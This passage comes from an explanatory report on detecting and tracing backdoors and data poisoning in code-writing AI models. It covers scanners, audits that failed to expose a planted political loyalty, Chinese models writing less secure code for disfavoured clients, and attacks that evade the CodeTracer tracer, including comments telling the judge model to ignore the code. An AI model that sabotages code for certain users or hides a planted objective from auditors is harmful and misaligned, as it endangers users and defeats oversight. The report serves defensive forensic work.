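3. Convert every line of the results into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and replace variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in these details now count as the same.
4. Go through the results line by line, grouping those with the same structure, and continue only with a group that dominates.
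5. Restore the most common arguments in the surviving pattern, and ask another language model, GPT-5-mini, whether it contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, report the model as poisoned. If not, return to step 2 with the next token in the vocabulary.

A group dominates if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. Suppose the 20 results fall into groups of 14, 3 and 3. The group of 14 dominates, and the scan follows it to the next line. If no group dominates, CodeScan computes the entropy of the group sizes:

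*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of results in group *i*. The maximum for *K* groups is log₂ *K*. If *H* exceeds 85% of the maximum, the results have too little in common and the scan stops following them. Groups of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 have an entropy of 2.57 out of a possible 2.58, so they would end the search at that line. Between these extremes, the scan follows the two largest groups.

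Because CodeScan uses syntax trees, it recovers planted code much more often than an earlier scanner, BAIT. BAIT looks for completions that repeat token by token, so it can miss a flaw when the variable names change, and it can flag an ordinary list of months as planted code. When Yan and colleagues gave both scanners the correct first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in 36 of 84 poisoned models and CodeScan in 82.

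In the full test, without that help, CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, 90 poisoned and 27 clean. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned models caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was about 0.98. A detection counted only if the recovered code contained the planted flaw. Yan and colleagues report low false positive rates, but with 27 clean models, a single false alarm would make the rate 3.7%.

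The scan also depends on choosing the right vulnerability to look for. Yan and colleagues tested for the three that attackers had planted: unsafe web templates, disabled certificate checks and servers that accept connections from any network. In a real case, an investigator would have to test for more. Each type takes 640,000 completions on a clean model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because the scan stops early only when it finds something. CodeScan would also clear Mada's models, because the line they add is harmless. More seriously, it could clear a model that makes a different mistake each time, since no single structure would recur.

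### Questioning the model

Auditors can also look for hidden behaviour without deciding in advance what form it takes. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one group trained models with hidden objectives, and other teams with different degrees of access to the models tried to find those objectives. Success depended on the level of access. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that examine a model's internal features could recover the objectives, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never did.

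Their own experiment concerns a narrow secret loyalty, an objective that serves one person or organisation and becomes active only in particular circumstances. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, up to 32 billion weights, to favour a certain politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even with violence or sabotage. It did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not. When the views favoured another politician, the rate was at most 1%.

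Lamerton and Roger then audited these models, and four variants, with five techniques. They asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the opening words of its answer, did the same for its private scratchpad, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Some auditors knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, others knew only that it might have a secret loyalty, and others knew the circumstances that activated the loyalty. None of the 3,150 answers these auditors got from the seven models revealed the loyalty.

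Knowing the politician's name helped a little. The best technique then exposed the loyalty in 5 of 30 answers (17%) from one model. In the three variants whose poisoned examples made up 12.5% or less of the training data, no technique exposed it in more than 3% of answers.

An automated auditor called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did no better when it was not given the name. Its results were hard to interpret even when it had full details of the loyalty. The behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models, but the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before any tampering.

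This experiment tested political advice, not code, and used only ten prompts per technique, so a more persistent auditor might find more. But the only information that helped was who stood to benefit, and an investigator of a coding model can similarly guess whom an attacker would want to harm.

### Comparing the code written for different clients

To test such a guess, the investigator gives the model the same task many times, changing only the stated client, and compares how often the code is flawed. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an early test like this on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The security company wrote 50 coding tasks and paired each with 121 system prompts, most of which named a type of client, a place or a political group. It ran every combination five times. Another language model rated the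 security of the code, and its ratings of whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers.

Without any such additions, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The second figure is based on 250 answers. If the first is too, the p-value for the difference is about 0.03. That is weak evidence when 120 additions are compared with the baseline, because about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. However, CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It is unlikely that several groups the Chinese government opposes would show this effect by chance.

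The consulting firm Booz Allen tested a wider range of models in May 2026 (Help Net Security, *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*). According to the technical appendix to its report, *What’s in America’s Code?*, three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, while the one American model did not. The worst of them produced 130% more vulnerabilities. Booz Allen included neutral clients, such as a restaurant and a football fan club, to distinguish the effect of a particular client from the effect of naming any client.

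Refusals weaken its results. The models declined so many requests that only 1,016 of 3,389 runs produced code to score, an average of between seven and eight for each combination of the five models and 27 client descriptions. Refusals can also distort the comparison between clients. If a model declines the hard tasks for one client but attempts them for another, the scored samples contain different mixes of tasks.

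Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models, ran a narrower but better controlled experiment in October 2026, which Luria (2026) describes in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*. Hirundo repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret. The prompts differed only in how they described the client. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, and counted a flaw only if an attack worked. It tested 190 apps for each named client and 380 for neutral ones.

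According to the news report *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral clients. The gap remained in a smaller set of prompts that asked for secure code, where 74% of the apps for the US contractor were open to attack, compared with 59% for neutral clients.

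Hirundo chose this web service because it had shown the clearest gap in a trial of 11 tasks, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other kinds of software. The company also offers a modified model as the remedy. By 1 November, nobody appeared to have replicated the result.

### Why a difference does not show intent

Hirundo says it cannot tell from its study whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Either poisoning by an attacker or ordinary training could produce such a pattern. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association spread to the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

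Hirundo's second experiment fits that explanation. The company used further training to remove the model's political alignment, and none of the three gaps remained statistically significant. This is evidence that the cause lay in the weights. It also suggests that the insecure code was connected with the political training, although a planted backdoor might have disappeared in the same way. Testing a second copy of the model that had unlearned an unrelated subject would help rule out the possibility that any further training closes the gap. However, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the modified model still showed one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral client.

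The code's users are at risk either way, and may need to repair it before anyone knows the cause. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence from outside the model, such as poisoned training examples and a record of who supplied them.

### How many samples a comparison needs

Suppose a model writes flawed code 10% of the time, and a backdoor raises this to 12% for one client. To detect the difference, the investigator needs a sample from each context of about

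*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two flaw rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 samples in each group.

Now suppose the investigator doesn't know which client matters and compares all of the model's code with code from a clean model that has the same ordinary flaw rate. If 1% of contexts carry the trigger, the model's overall flaw rate is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 12% = 10.02%. The difference to detect is now 0.02 percentage points instead of 2, and because the formula squares the difference, the sample must be nearly ten thousand times larger.

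| Comparison | Flaw rates | Samples needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the targeted client only | 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| All code, with the trigger in 10% of contexts | 10% and 10.2% | 356,000 |
| All code, with the trigger in 1% of contexts | 10% and 10.02% | 35 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, no client and Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 410 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Chinese and US contractors | 59% and 70% | 290 |

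CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each system prompt and Hirundo had 190 apps for each contractor. Studies of this size would miss real gaps as large as the published ones about four times in ten. Small studies that find a significant difference also tend to overestimate it, so the true gaps may be smaller.

Mistakes in judging the code further increase the number of samples needed. If a judge mislabels 9% of safe code and 9% of flawed code, true flaw rates of 10% and 12% are measured as 17.2% and 18.8%. The investigator then needs about 8,600 samples per group instead of 3,800. Hirundo's working attacks are a better measure because a successful attack leaves little doubt that the flaw is real.

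### Choosing the contexts

Testing many contexts separately takes far fewer samples than pooling them, even after correcting for the extra chances of a false alarm. With 100 contexts, the investigator can divide the 5% threshold by 100, which raises the number of samples needed per context to about 9,100. Including a baseline group, the total is roughly 920,000, compared with 70 million for the two pooled groups. This smaller total is enough only if one of the 100 contexts matches the trigger. If the trigger requires both a defence contractor as the client and a particular programming language, but the contexts differ only in the client, most of the signal disappears again.

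A promising list therefore starts with the people an attacker would most want to harm, and adds results from the other searches, such as prompts near the top of Haselhorst's ranking. The tasks must be the same for every entry on the list. Real code for a weapons system and real code for a restaurant differ in difficulty, so their flaw rates would differ even if a model with no backdoor wrote both.

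Each comparison should also change only one thing. A US defence contractor differs from a football fan club in both country and business, so either could explain a gap between them. Comparing US and Chinese defence contractors isolates the effect of country. Booz Allen similarly paired requests about China with otherwise identical requests about Russia.

The list should also vary details other than client names. Microsoft's test models responded to a date, those of Hu and colleagues to a folder path, and Mada's to kernel code.

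## How can a bad output be traced to its cause, and the start of the problem dated?

An investigator can work backwards from one harmful output to the training material that taught the model to produce it. That material may show who planted the flaw and what else they planted. Old copies of the model and the provider's logs can show when the model acquired the flaw and who used the model afterwards.

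### From one bad completion to the files behind it

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method designed for a company that has fine-tuned a code-completion model and receives a complaint from a user. CodeTracer needs only one reported completion and the files used for fine-tuning.

In one example, a user starts the function `show_add_user()` with a comment asking for the secure way to process a web template. The model imports the template library jinja2 under the name `alias`, opens a file and returns `alias.Template(f.read()).render()`. This is the unsafe rendering that CodeScan also looked for, but a text search for `jinja2.Template` would miss it. CodeTracer traces the output in three steps.

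1. **Describe the flaw.** A language model, GPT-4.1 in the tests, turns the prompt and completion into a structured record called a fingerprint. It names the problem ("Unsafe Template Rendering"), reduces the code to a standard form, `Template(untrusted_input).render()`, and lists disguises an attacker might use, such as renaming the library. It also contains the bad code itself.
2. **Find similar files.** A code encoder, a model that turns code into a list of numbers, processes the bad code and every function in the training files. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest similarity scores.
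3. **Judge each file.** The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and answers whether it shows the same unsafe behaviour.

The score in step 2 is

*score(file) = max over functions i of cos(E(c), E(fᵢ))*

where *c* is the bad code, *fᵢ* is the file's *i*-th function and *E* is the encoder's output. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Taking the maximum keeps a short piece of planted code from getting lost in a long file. If one function scores 0.9 and nine others score 0.2, the file's score is 0.9, whereas the average would be only 0.27.

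### How well CodeTracer works

Gao, Quan and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, on 80,000 clean Python files and usually 20 poisoned ones. They used eight published attacks to plant the same three flaws as in the CodeScan tests. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files for any combination of attack and flaw. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the traced files reduced the attacks' success rate on targeted prompts from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less.

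Two further attacks targeted CodeTracer. Padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code raised the share of poisoned files it missed to 5%, while adding comments that told the language model to ignore the code raised it only to 2%. CodeTracer also missed no more than 2% when the researchers hid the poisoned files among 8 million clean ones.

The ten other forensic methods in the main comparison missed between 17% and 100% of the poisoned files. The comparison is a weak test because most of those methods solve a different problem, such as finding which document in a prompt misled a model.

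Many of the files CodeTracer flags are clean, despite its reported false positive rate of 0.00. It checks only 500 files, so the rate could not exceed about 0.6% even if it flagged all of them. For the simplest attack with the unsafe template, it flagged 40 clean files and about 20 poisoned ones, so about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. Across all the attacks that planted 20 files, only 22% to 44% of the flags were correct. For TrojanPuzzle, an attack that plants 140 files, at least 72% were correct.

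Some of the wrongly flagged files may contain the same mistake, made innocently, since step 3 checks only for unsafe behaviour. Deleting 40 wrongly flagged files from 80,000 does a model little harm, but an investigator who treated every flag as evidence of sabotage would accuse dozens of innocent programmers. A person can check 60 files in a day or two, whereas earlier methods left far more to check. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster et al., 2020) tested two that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal representations, and they wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean files. Even 18% of 80,000 files is more than 14,000.

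CodeTracer can't start until someone notices a bad completion. It also relies on honest reports. An attacker could invent a completion to cast suspicion on someone else's code, so Gao, Quan and colleagues suggest that a person review reports first. The company must have kept all its fine-tuning data. The method also assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so it wouldn't work on the pre-training attack that Hu and colleagues demonstrated. Nobody has yet tested it on coding agents, which may spread a harmful act over many commands.

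### When the cause does not resemble the effect

CodeTracer works because the planted files contain the same flaw as the output. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which the planted data does not visibly resemble the output. They told one model to love the United Kingdom and answer briefly, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. The remaining answers included a temperature conversion and a definition of an API. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the United Kingdom.

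None of eleven defences that inspect or rewrite the data reliably stopped the attack, even when the filtering model knew exactly how the attack worked. However, the attack planted attitudes rather than insecure code, and its strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, with most of the experiments using only poisoned examples. An attacker who can slip only 20 files into 80,000 probably needs files that show the flaw openly.

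Harmless-looking data can also have unintended side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a set of business exercises that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after release. They generated thousands of datasets with similarly unexpected effects and asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of some. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator who reads such data after a problem appears might also fail to recognise it as the cause.

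An investigator can instead calculate how much each training example pushed the model towards the bad output. The standard method uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the result. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this scales badly because each example's influence is spread thinly over an enormous number of weights, and proposes tracing influence through the model's internal representations instead. *DebugLM* (2026) requires the developer to train the model to associate its behaviour with tags for its data sources. This could identify a suspect dataset, but an investigator can't add the tags to a model that was trained without them.

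Investigators can also change a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes. The research institute Ai2 (2026) describes how the company Goodfire did this with Ai2's open model Olmo 3. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Olmo 3 had become more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs that marked the harmful answer as the better one, then tested changes to those pairs. It could do so because Ai2 had published the pairs, the training recipe and intermediate checkpoints.

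The cause may be the reward used in training rather than the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

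By then, the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also contained many mentions of goblins, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. A search for similar files would have found the examples that helped spread the habit but missed the reward that started it. If an attacker had tampered with a reward, removing the files alone would leave the cause in place.

### Searching the checkpoints

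Investigators can find out when a model acquired a backdoor by testing its saved checkpoints with the known trigger. To avoid testing every checkpoint, they can use a binary search, in which they test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat.

Suppose a company trained a coding model from 1 March to 29 May and saved one checkpoint a day, 90 in all. The last one has the backdoor. The investigators test these seven:

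| Checkpoint | Result | The first affected checkpoint is from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Clean | 15 April to 29 May |
| 6 May | Affected | 15 April to 6 May |
| 25 April | Affected | 15 to 25 April |
| 19 April | Clean | 20 to 25 April |
| 22 April | Clean | 23 to 25 April |
| 23 April | Clean | 24 or 25 April |
| 24 April | Affected | 24 April |

Investigators should search for the poison in the data the model trained on before 24 April as well as in that day's data. Souly and colleagues created backdoors with 250 planted documents but failed with 100, so the model has to train on many before the behaviour appears. If the attacker's 250 documents were spread evenly over the 90 days, the model had already trained on 150 of them by the last clean checkpoint, and the data from 24 April would contain only two or three. The date is therefore more useful for identifying which later models are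 affected than for locating the poison.

Binary search also assumes that a backdoor stays once it has appeared. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, their backdoors weakened unevenly. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A checkpoint could therefore test clean because the backdoor had temporarily weakened. Testing a few extra checkpoints on both sides of the apparent start guards against this.

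Random error can also send the search into the wrong half. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, seven tests have a 30% chance of including at least one error. A backdoor that responds to nearly every trigger is easy to test reliably, but one that only slightly raises the rate of flawed code requires thousands of samples per checkpoint.

Some backdoors don't show until later training. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training can't yet work as an agent, so testing it directly can't show whether it would run an attacker's command. Investigators can give every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before testing it. SII and Xinxu AI's *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-weight model, describes doing this with 23 checkpoints to measure ability. Over one stretch of training, the checkpoints' scores before fine-tuning barely moved, but their scores after fine-tuning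 rose from 65.3 to 66.8. A developing backdoor could also show up only after fine-tuning.

If the company did not save the checkpoint that investigators need, they may be able to recreate it by repeating the training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes experiments that recorded only hashes of the model's state during the first run, then repeated the run from the same random seed and saved the chosen checkpoints. Matching hashes confirmed that the copies were exact. Repeating the pre-training of a large commercial model would be far more expensive, and small faults can make an exact repeat impossible. In the *No Second Run* project, restarting the training on a different hardware configuration changed the order in which the model read its data, until the team fixed the fault.

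### Running the training data through the model again

Checkpoint tests need a trigger, but investigators may have only a bad output. Banerjee proposes running the finished model on all its training data again and watching for misbehaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, the model should misbehave when it reaches them, which would reveal the backdoor and what sets it off. Banerjee notes that this would take a lot of computation, that the stored data must be protected from tampering, and that investigators may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The essay reports no test of the idea.

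A rough calculation shows how hard this would be for pre-training data. The model in *No Second Run* was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, not counting repeats, which would make 10.5 billion prompts of 1,000 tokens each. Processing these prompts takes about a third of the computation of training on the same text, and the model must also write a continuation for each one. If the monitor wrongly flags one continuation in 10,000, it raises about a million false alarms, while there are perhaps 250 planted documents to find. Splitting the text can also hide a backdoor, because a passage that ends before the trigger won't activate it.

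Investigators could reduce the false alarms by looking for words that recur across many flagged passages, or by running the same prompts through an earlier, clean checkpoint and keeping only the prompts on which the two models differ. They could also start with the fine-tuning data, which is much smaller. The CodeTracer tests used eighty thousand files, which would be manageable even with several cuts in each.

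The method can miss a trigger that never appears in the data. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film, although no training example had paired that year with that behaviour.

Some poisoning attacks use no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes attacks that replace safe code in the training data with a vulnerable equivalent and leave the accompanying description unchanged. Prompting the model with those descriptions might expose the flawed code, if the monitor recognises it. Investigators could then test the checkpoints with the same descriptions instead of a trigger.

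### From an affected checkpoint to an exposure window

The exposure window, the period in which a backdoored model endangered users, runs from when anyone first used a model descended from an affected checkpoint to when the last server stopped running it. The company's release records show the first date, and its serving logs show the second. The window rarely starts on the date the model acquired the backdoor.

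Suppose the company in the example gave selected customers a preview on 20 July and released the model to everyone on 3 August. It discovered the backdoor on 16 November and announced the next day that it was withdrawing the model, but a cloud partner kept serving it until 19 November. The correct window runs from 20 July to 19 November.

Suppose instead that every training checkpoint is clean, including the one the company released. Someone must have altered the model later. Once a week, the company compared the hash of the weights on its servers with the original. The hashes matched on 2 September but not on 9 September. The suspect period has to start on 2 September, because the change could have happened at any time after that check.

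| Situation | Window opens | Window closes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from training, with full release and serving logs | 20 July | 19 November | 123 days |
| Backdoor from training, with only the public announcements | 3 August | 17 November | 107 days |
| Changed after release, with weekly hash checks | 2 September | 19 November | 79 days |
| Changed after release, with no hash checks | 20 July | 19 November | 123 days |

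Investigators who relied on the announcements would miss 16 days of code, including everything the preview customers wrote before the general release. Without hash checks, investigators would have to examine 44 days of code that was never at risk. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, the window is about nine months.

A window can apply to only some users. Anthropic's routing fault at first sent 0.8% of one model's requests to certain servers. If an intruder had put altered weights on those servers, investigators could have used a log of which server answered each request to rule out the rest of that model's early traffic. For an open-weight model, the window may never close, because people can keep running downloaded copies.

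Later models may need their own exposure windows. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the goblin habit, and the new model had the habit too. If a compromised model writes training examples for its successor, withdrawing the old model does not end the exposure.

Saved outputs can help check these dates. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI measured a 175% increase in the use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers, though it thinks the habit may have started earlier. An investigator who knows what a planted flaw looks like can search stored answers for it in the same way. If the flaw appears before the start of the window, the window or the explanation is probably wrong. Not finding it proves little, because the trigger may not have come up.

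### The records an investigator needs

A provider has to keep most of the evidence before it knows that it will need it.

| Record | What it allows investigators to do |
|---|---|
| Every training file, with its source, collection date and hash | Search for the cause and identify the supplier |
| The order in which the model read the files | Tell which files it had read by each checkpoint |
| Checkpoints, random seeds, training code, rewards and settings | Date the change, or recreate a missing checkpoint |
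| The checkpoint behind each release, and any models that wrote its training data | Find other affected models |
| Hashes of the weights, adapters and system prompts on each server, with times | Fix the exposure window |

Good records can make tracing quick. The model in *No Second Run* responded to the one-word prompt "deepseek" with what looked like a secret access key, followed by endless copies of the same configuration text. AI agents searched all 1,053 parts of the training data for the pattern, then worked back through the processing stages to configuration files that nobody had cleaned properly. In about a month, the project solved five problems that cut across its data, software and training settings. These problems were accidents, and nobody was trying to hide the cause.

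An attacker inside the company could delete the poisoned files after training, or add files that never appear in the records. The company therefore has to store the hashes and logs where the people and systems involved in training cannot change them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends tracking all training data in this way. According to the paper, leading AI companies probably did not do this as of January 2026, and probably did not reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model either. If that is still true, investigators may have to suspect everything a compromised model has written since its release.

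## What records show which code the model wrote?

Investigators know what to look for from the exposure window and the model version. To find the code, they need records that connect a model to particular lines in a repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. Four kinds of record can partly make this connection.

| Record | What it holds | Who has it | How long it lasts | Exact model version? |
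|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer in a commit message | Name of the tool, sometimes the model | Anyone with a copy of the repository | As long as the commit | Sometimes |
| Line-level record (Agent Trace, Git AI) | Files, line numbers, tool, model, link to the conversation | The project or its tool vendor | As long as the holder chooses | Optional |
| Coding tool's session log | Prompts, answers, edits and commands | The developer | Until the developer or the tool deletes it | Usually the name the tool requested |
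| Provider's request log | Customer, time, model, perhaps the full text | The provider | Depends on the contract and the customer's settings | Yes, if it also identifies the weights |

### Commit trailers

A trailer is a labelled line at the end of a commit message. GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, recommends `Co-authored-by:` for naming a second author, and many coding agents add their own names this way. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories by searching trailers and author names. The search had to ignore capitalization because some agents write `Co-Authored-By:`.

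Anyone with a copy of the repository can run such a search in minutes. The result may still be too vague, because a line such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude` identifies a family of models, not a version. In *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, Spinellis (2026) proposes fuller trailers with separate lines for the tool, the model, the prompts and the model's role. One purpose is to help developers who discover a problem long after the code was written find other problems with the same cause.

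Trailers are also optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. In three consecutive releases, Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot, GitHub's assistant, in trailers. A sudden drop in trailers may therefore reflect a software update rather than less use of AI. *AgenTag* (2026) points out that the account that submitted the code isn't conclusive evidence either, because it may belong to a developer whose agent wrote the code.

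### An Agent Trace record, field by field

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for recording AI contributions line by line. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) saw early support for it in the coding tools Cline and OpenCode. The specification's example record covers two files. These are the fields for the first:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
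| `version` | 0.1.0 | Version of the record format |
| `id` | A long random string | Distinguishes this record from all others |
| `timestamp` | 23 January 2026, 14:30 UTC | When the tool made the record |
| `vcs` | git, a1b2c3d4… | The commit to which the line numbers refer |
| `tool` | cursor, 2.4.0 | The coding tool and its version |
| `path` | src/utils/parser.ts | The file |
| `url` | Link to conversation 12345 | Where to find the prompts and answers |
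| `contributor` | ai, anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, and the model |
| `ranges` | Lines 42 to 67 | The lines that the model wrote |
| `content_hash` | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | Hash of those lines, for finding them if they move |
| `related` | Link to a session | Other useful material |
| `metadata` | Confidence 0.95, a workspace number | Anything the vendor wants to add |

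For the second file, the record attributes 16 lines to `openai/gpt-4o`, an undated alias that can refer to more than one version of the model. For example, OpenAI changed the GPT-4o behind ChatGPT in April 2025 without renaming it. Only the provider knows which weights an alias referred to on a given day.

A valid record can still be of little use, because the specification requires only the format version, an identifier, a timestamp and a list of files with line ranges. Its smallest valid example attributes lines 1 to 50 of a file to `ai`, with no model, tool or commit. The specification allows only two numbers in the format version, but the published examples break this rule, so a strict search program would reject them.

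Git AI is an open-source extension to git, the program most projects use to keep their history. Supported agents report each edit to it as they work. The extension stores every edit as a small file of differences, marked as human or AI. When the developer commits, the extension combines these files into a log of line ranges and attaches it to the commit as a git note, which git stores beside the commit. The prompts and answers stay outside the repository, in a database on the developer's computer or on a server.

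Git AI's sample note shows that Copilot wrote eight lines in one session and that three of them remain in the commit, as lines 6 to 8. The note also contains the developer's name and email address. It lists the models in its two sessions as `codex-5.2` and `sonnet-4.5`, again without dates.

### Session logs and request logs

A coding tool's session log can include the commands an agent ran as well as the code it wrote. Investigators can compare the logged edits with the repository even if the project has no trailers or traces. But they need access to every developer's machine, and if an agent ran on a temporary cloud machine, its log disappears with the machine unless someone exports it.

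Of the four records, only the provider's request log can show which weights produced an answer. A coding tool logs the model name it requested. That name is wrong if a gateway sent the request to another model, and it stays the same if an intruder alters the weights on the provider's servers.

The provider does not see what the customer did with the answers. In Git AI's example, the provider's log could contain all eight lines that Copilot wrote, but it would not show that the developer kept three. How long requests are kept also varies, because some customers arrange for the provider to store no text. Suppose a provider deletes requests after 30 days and discovers on 16 November that someone altered its model on or after 2 September. It has no requests from before 17 October, so it is missing the first 45 days of a 79-day window that closed on 19 November.

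Investigators can search surviving logs even when there are millions of them. After four incidents in which Claude had unintended internet access during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic scanned stored transcripts for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. These transcripts came from evaluations, but searching customers' requests would raise questions of consent. Investigators would also need to use a different model to review a compromised model's logs.

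### From an exposure window to a suspect set

Suppose an intruder altered a model called `example/coder-3` after its release, and the exposure window runs from 2 September to 19 November. A company that used the model has Agent Trace records, which its investigators can use to build the suspect set in five steps.

1. Collect every record with a timestamp inside the window or shortly after it.
2. Keep the records that contain the name `example/coder-3`, and those whose model name is missing or could be an alias for it. The search has to cover individual line ranges too, because a range can have a different contributor from the rest of its conversation.
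3. List the commit, file and line range in each record. These are the lines that the model may have written.
4. Find out which of those lines survive. The command `git blame` shows, for each line of a file, the last commit that changed it and the line's number in that commit. A surviving line is suspect if a listed range contains that number.
5. Search for the content hashes, to find blocks that someone moved to another place or file.

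Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If a developer adds ten lines at the top of `parser.ts`, the line that was number 60 becomes number 70. An investigator who checks 70 against the range 42 to 67 will wrongly conclude that the model didn't write the line. Checking the older number, 60, gives the right answer because it falls within the range.

Six records might produce these decisions:

| Recorded | Model named | Lines | Decision |
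|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | example/coder-3 | 120 | Exclude, because the weights still matched their hash on 2 September |
| 14 September | example/coder-3 | 26 | Include |
| 3 October | example/coder-latest | 40 | Include unless the provider can show that the alias meant another version |
| 9 October | other/model-7 | 75 | Exclude, if no gateway could have redirected the request |
| 20 October | None | 50 | Include |
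| 20 November | example/coder-3 | 18 | Include unless the session log shows that the model wrote the lines after the window closed |

The suspect set has 134 lines. Only 26 come from a record with both a clear name and a clear date. The other 108 are included because the records are vague. Investigators must still decide what to do with code that has no record, which is nearly all the code in most projects.

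### How much code carries a marker

Studies of public repositories report what share of all code carries a marker. Nobody knows what share of AI-written code carries one, because measuring that would require finding the AI-written code that has no marker.

| Source | Code examined | Share with an AI marker |
|---|---|---|
| Horikawa and colleagues | 2.8 million commits in 1,226 repositories, June 2025 to August 2026 | 6.0% |
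| *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* | 2026 pull requests in the median of 11 quantum computing projects | 0.43% |
| *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* | 2026 pull requests in the median of 8 other scientific projects | 4.56% |
| Linuxiac | 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 | About 10% |

Horikawa and colleagues counted commits from five agents, and most of the commits came from Claude Code. They left out OpenAI's Codex because their search rules do not identify its commits. They also chose active, established repositories that had received at least one contribution from an agent, so the share in other repositories could be quite different.

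Project rules and individual habits strongly affect such figures. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that all eight non-quantum projects ask contributors to disclose AI use in pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse), but only three of the eleven quantum projects do. In one project, half of the 2026 commits carry a disclosure, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no agents' trailers in the repositories of three student cohorts, even though the students' written descriptions mentioned AI use.

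Searching for the names of AI tools finds more commits, but many of the results are ambiguous. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found that 95.2% mentioned AI tools in some way, but only 29.5% clearly attributed work to one. Researchers can also overlook markers. Horikawa and colleagues report that 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in a widely used dataset contained an agent's identifier.

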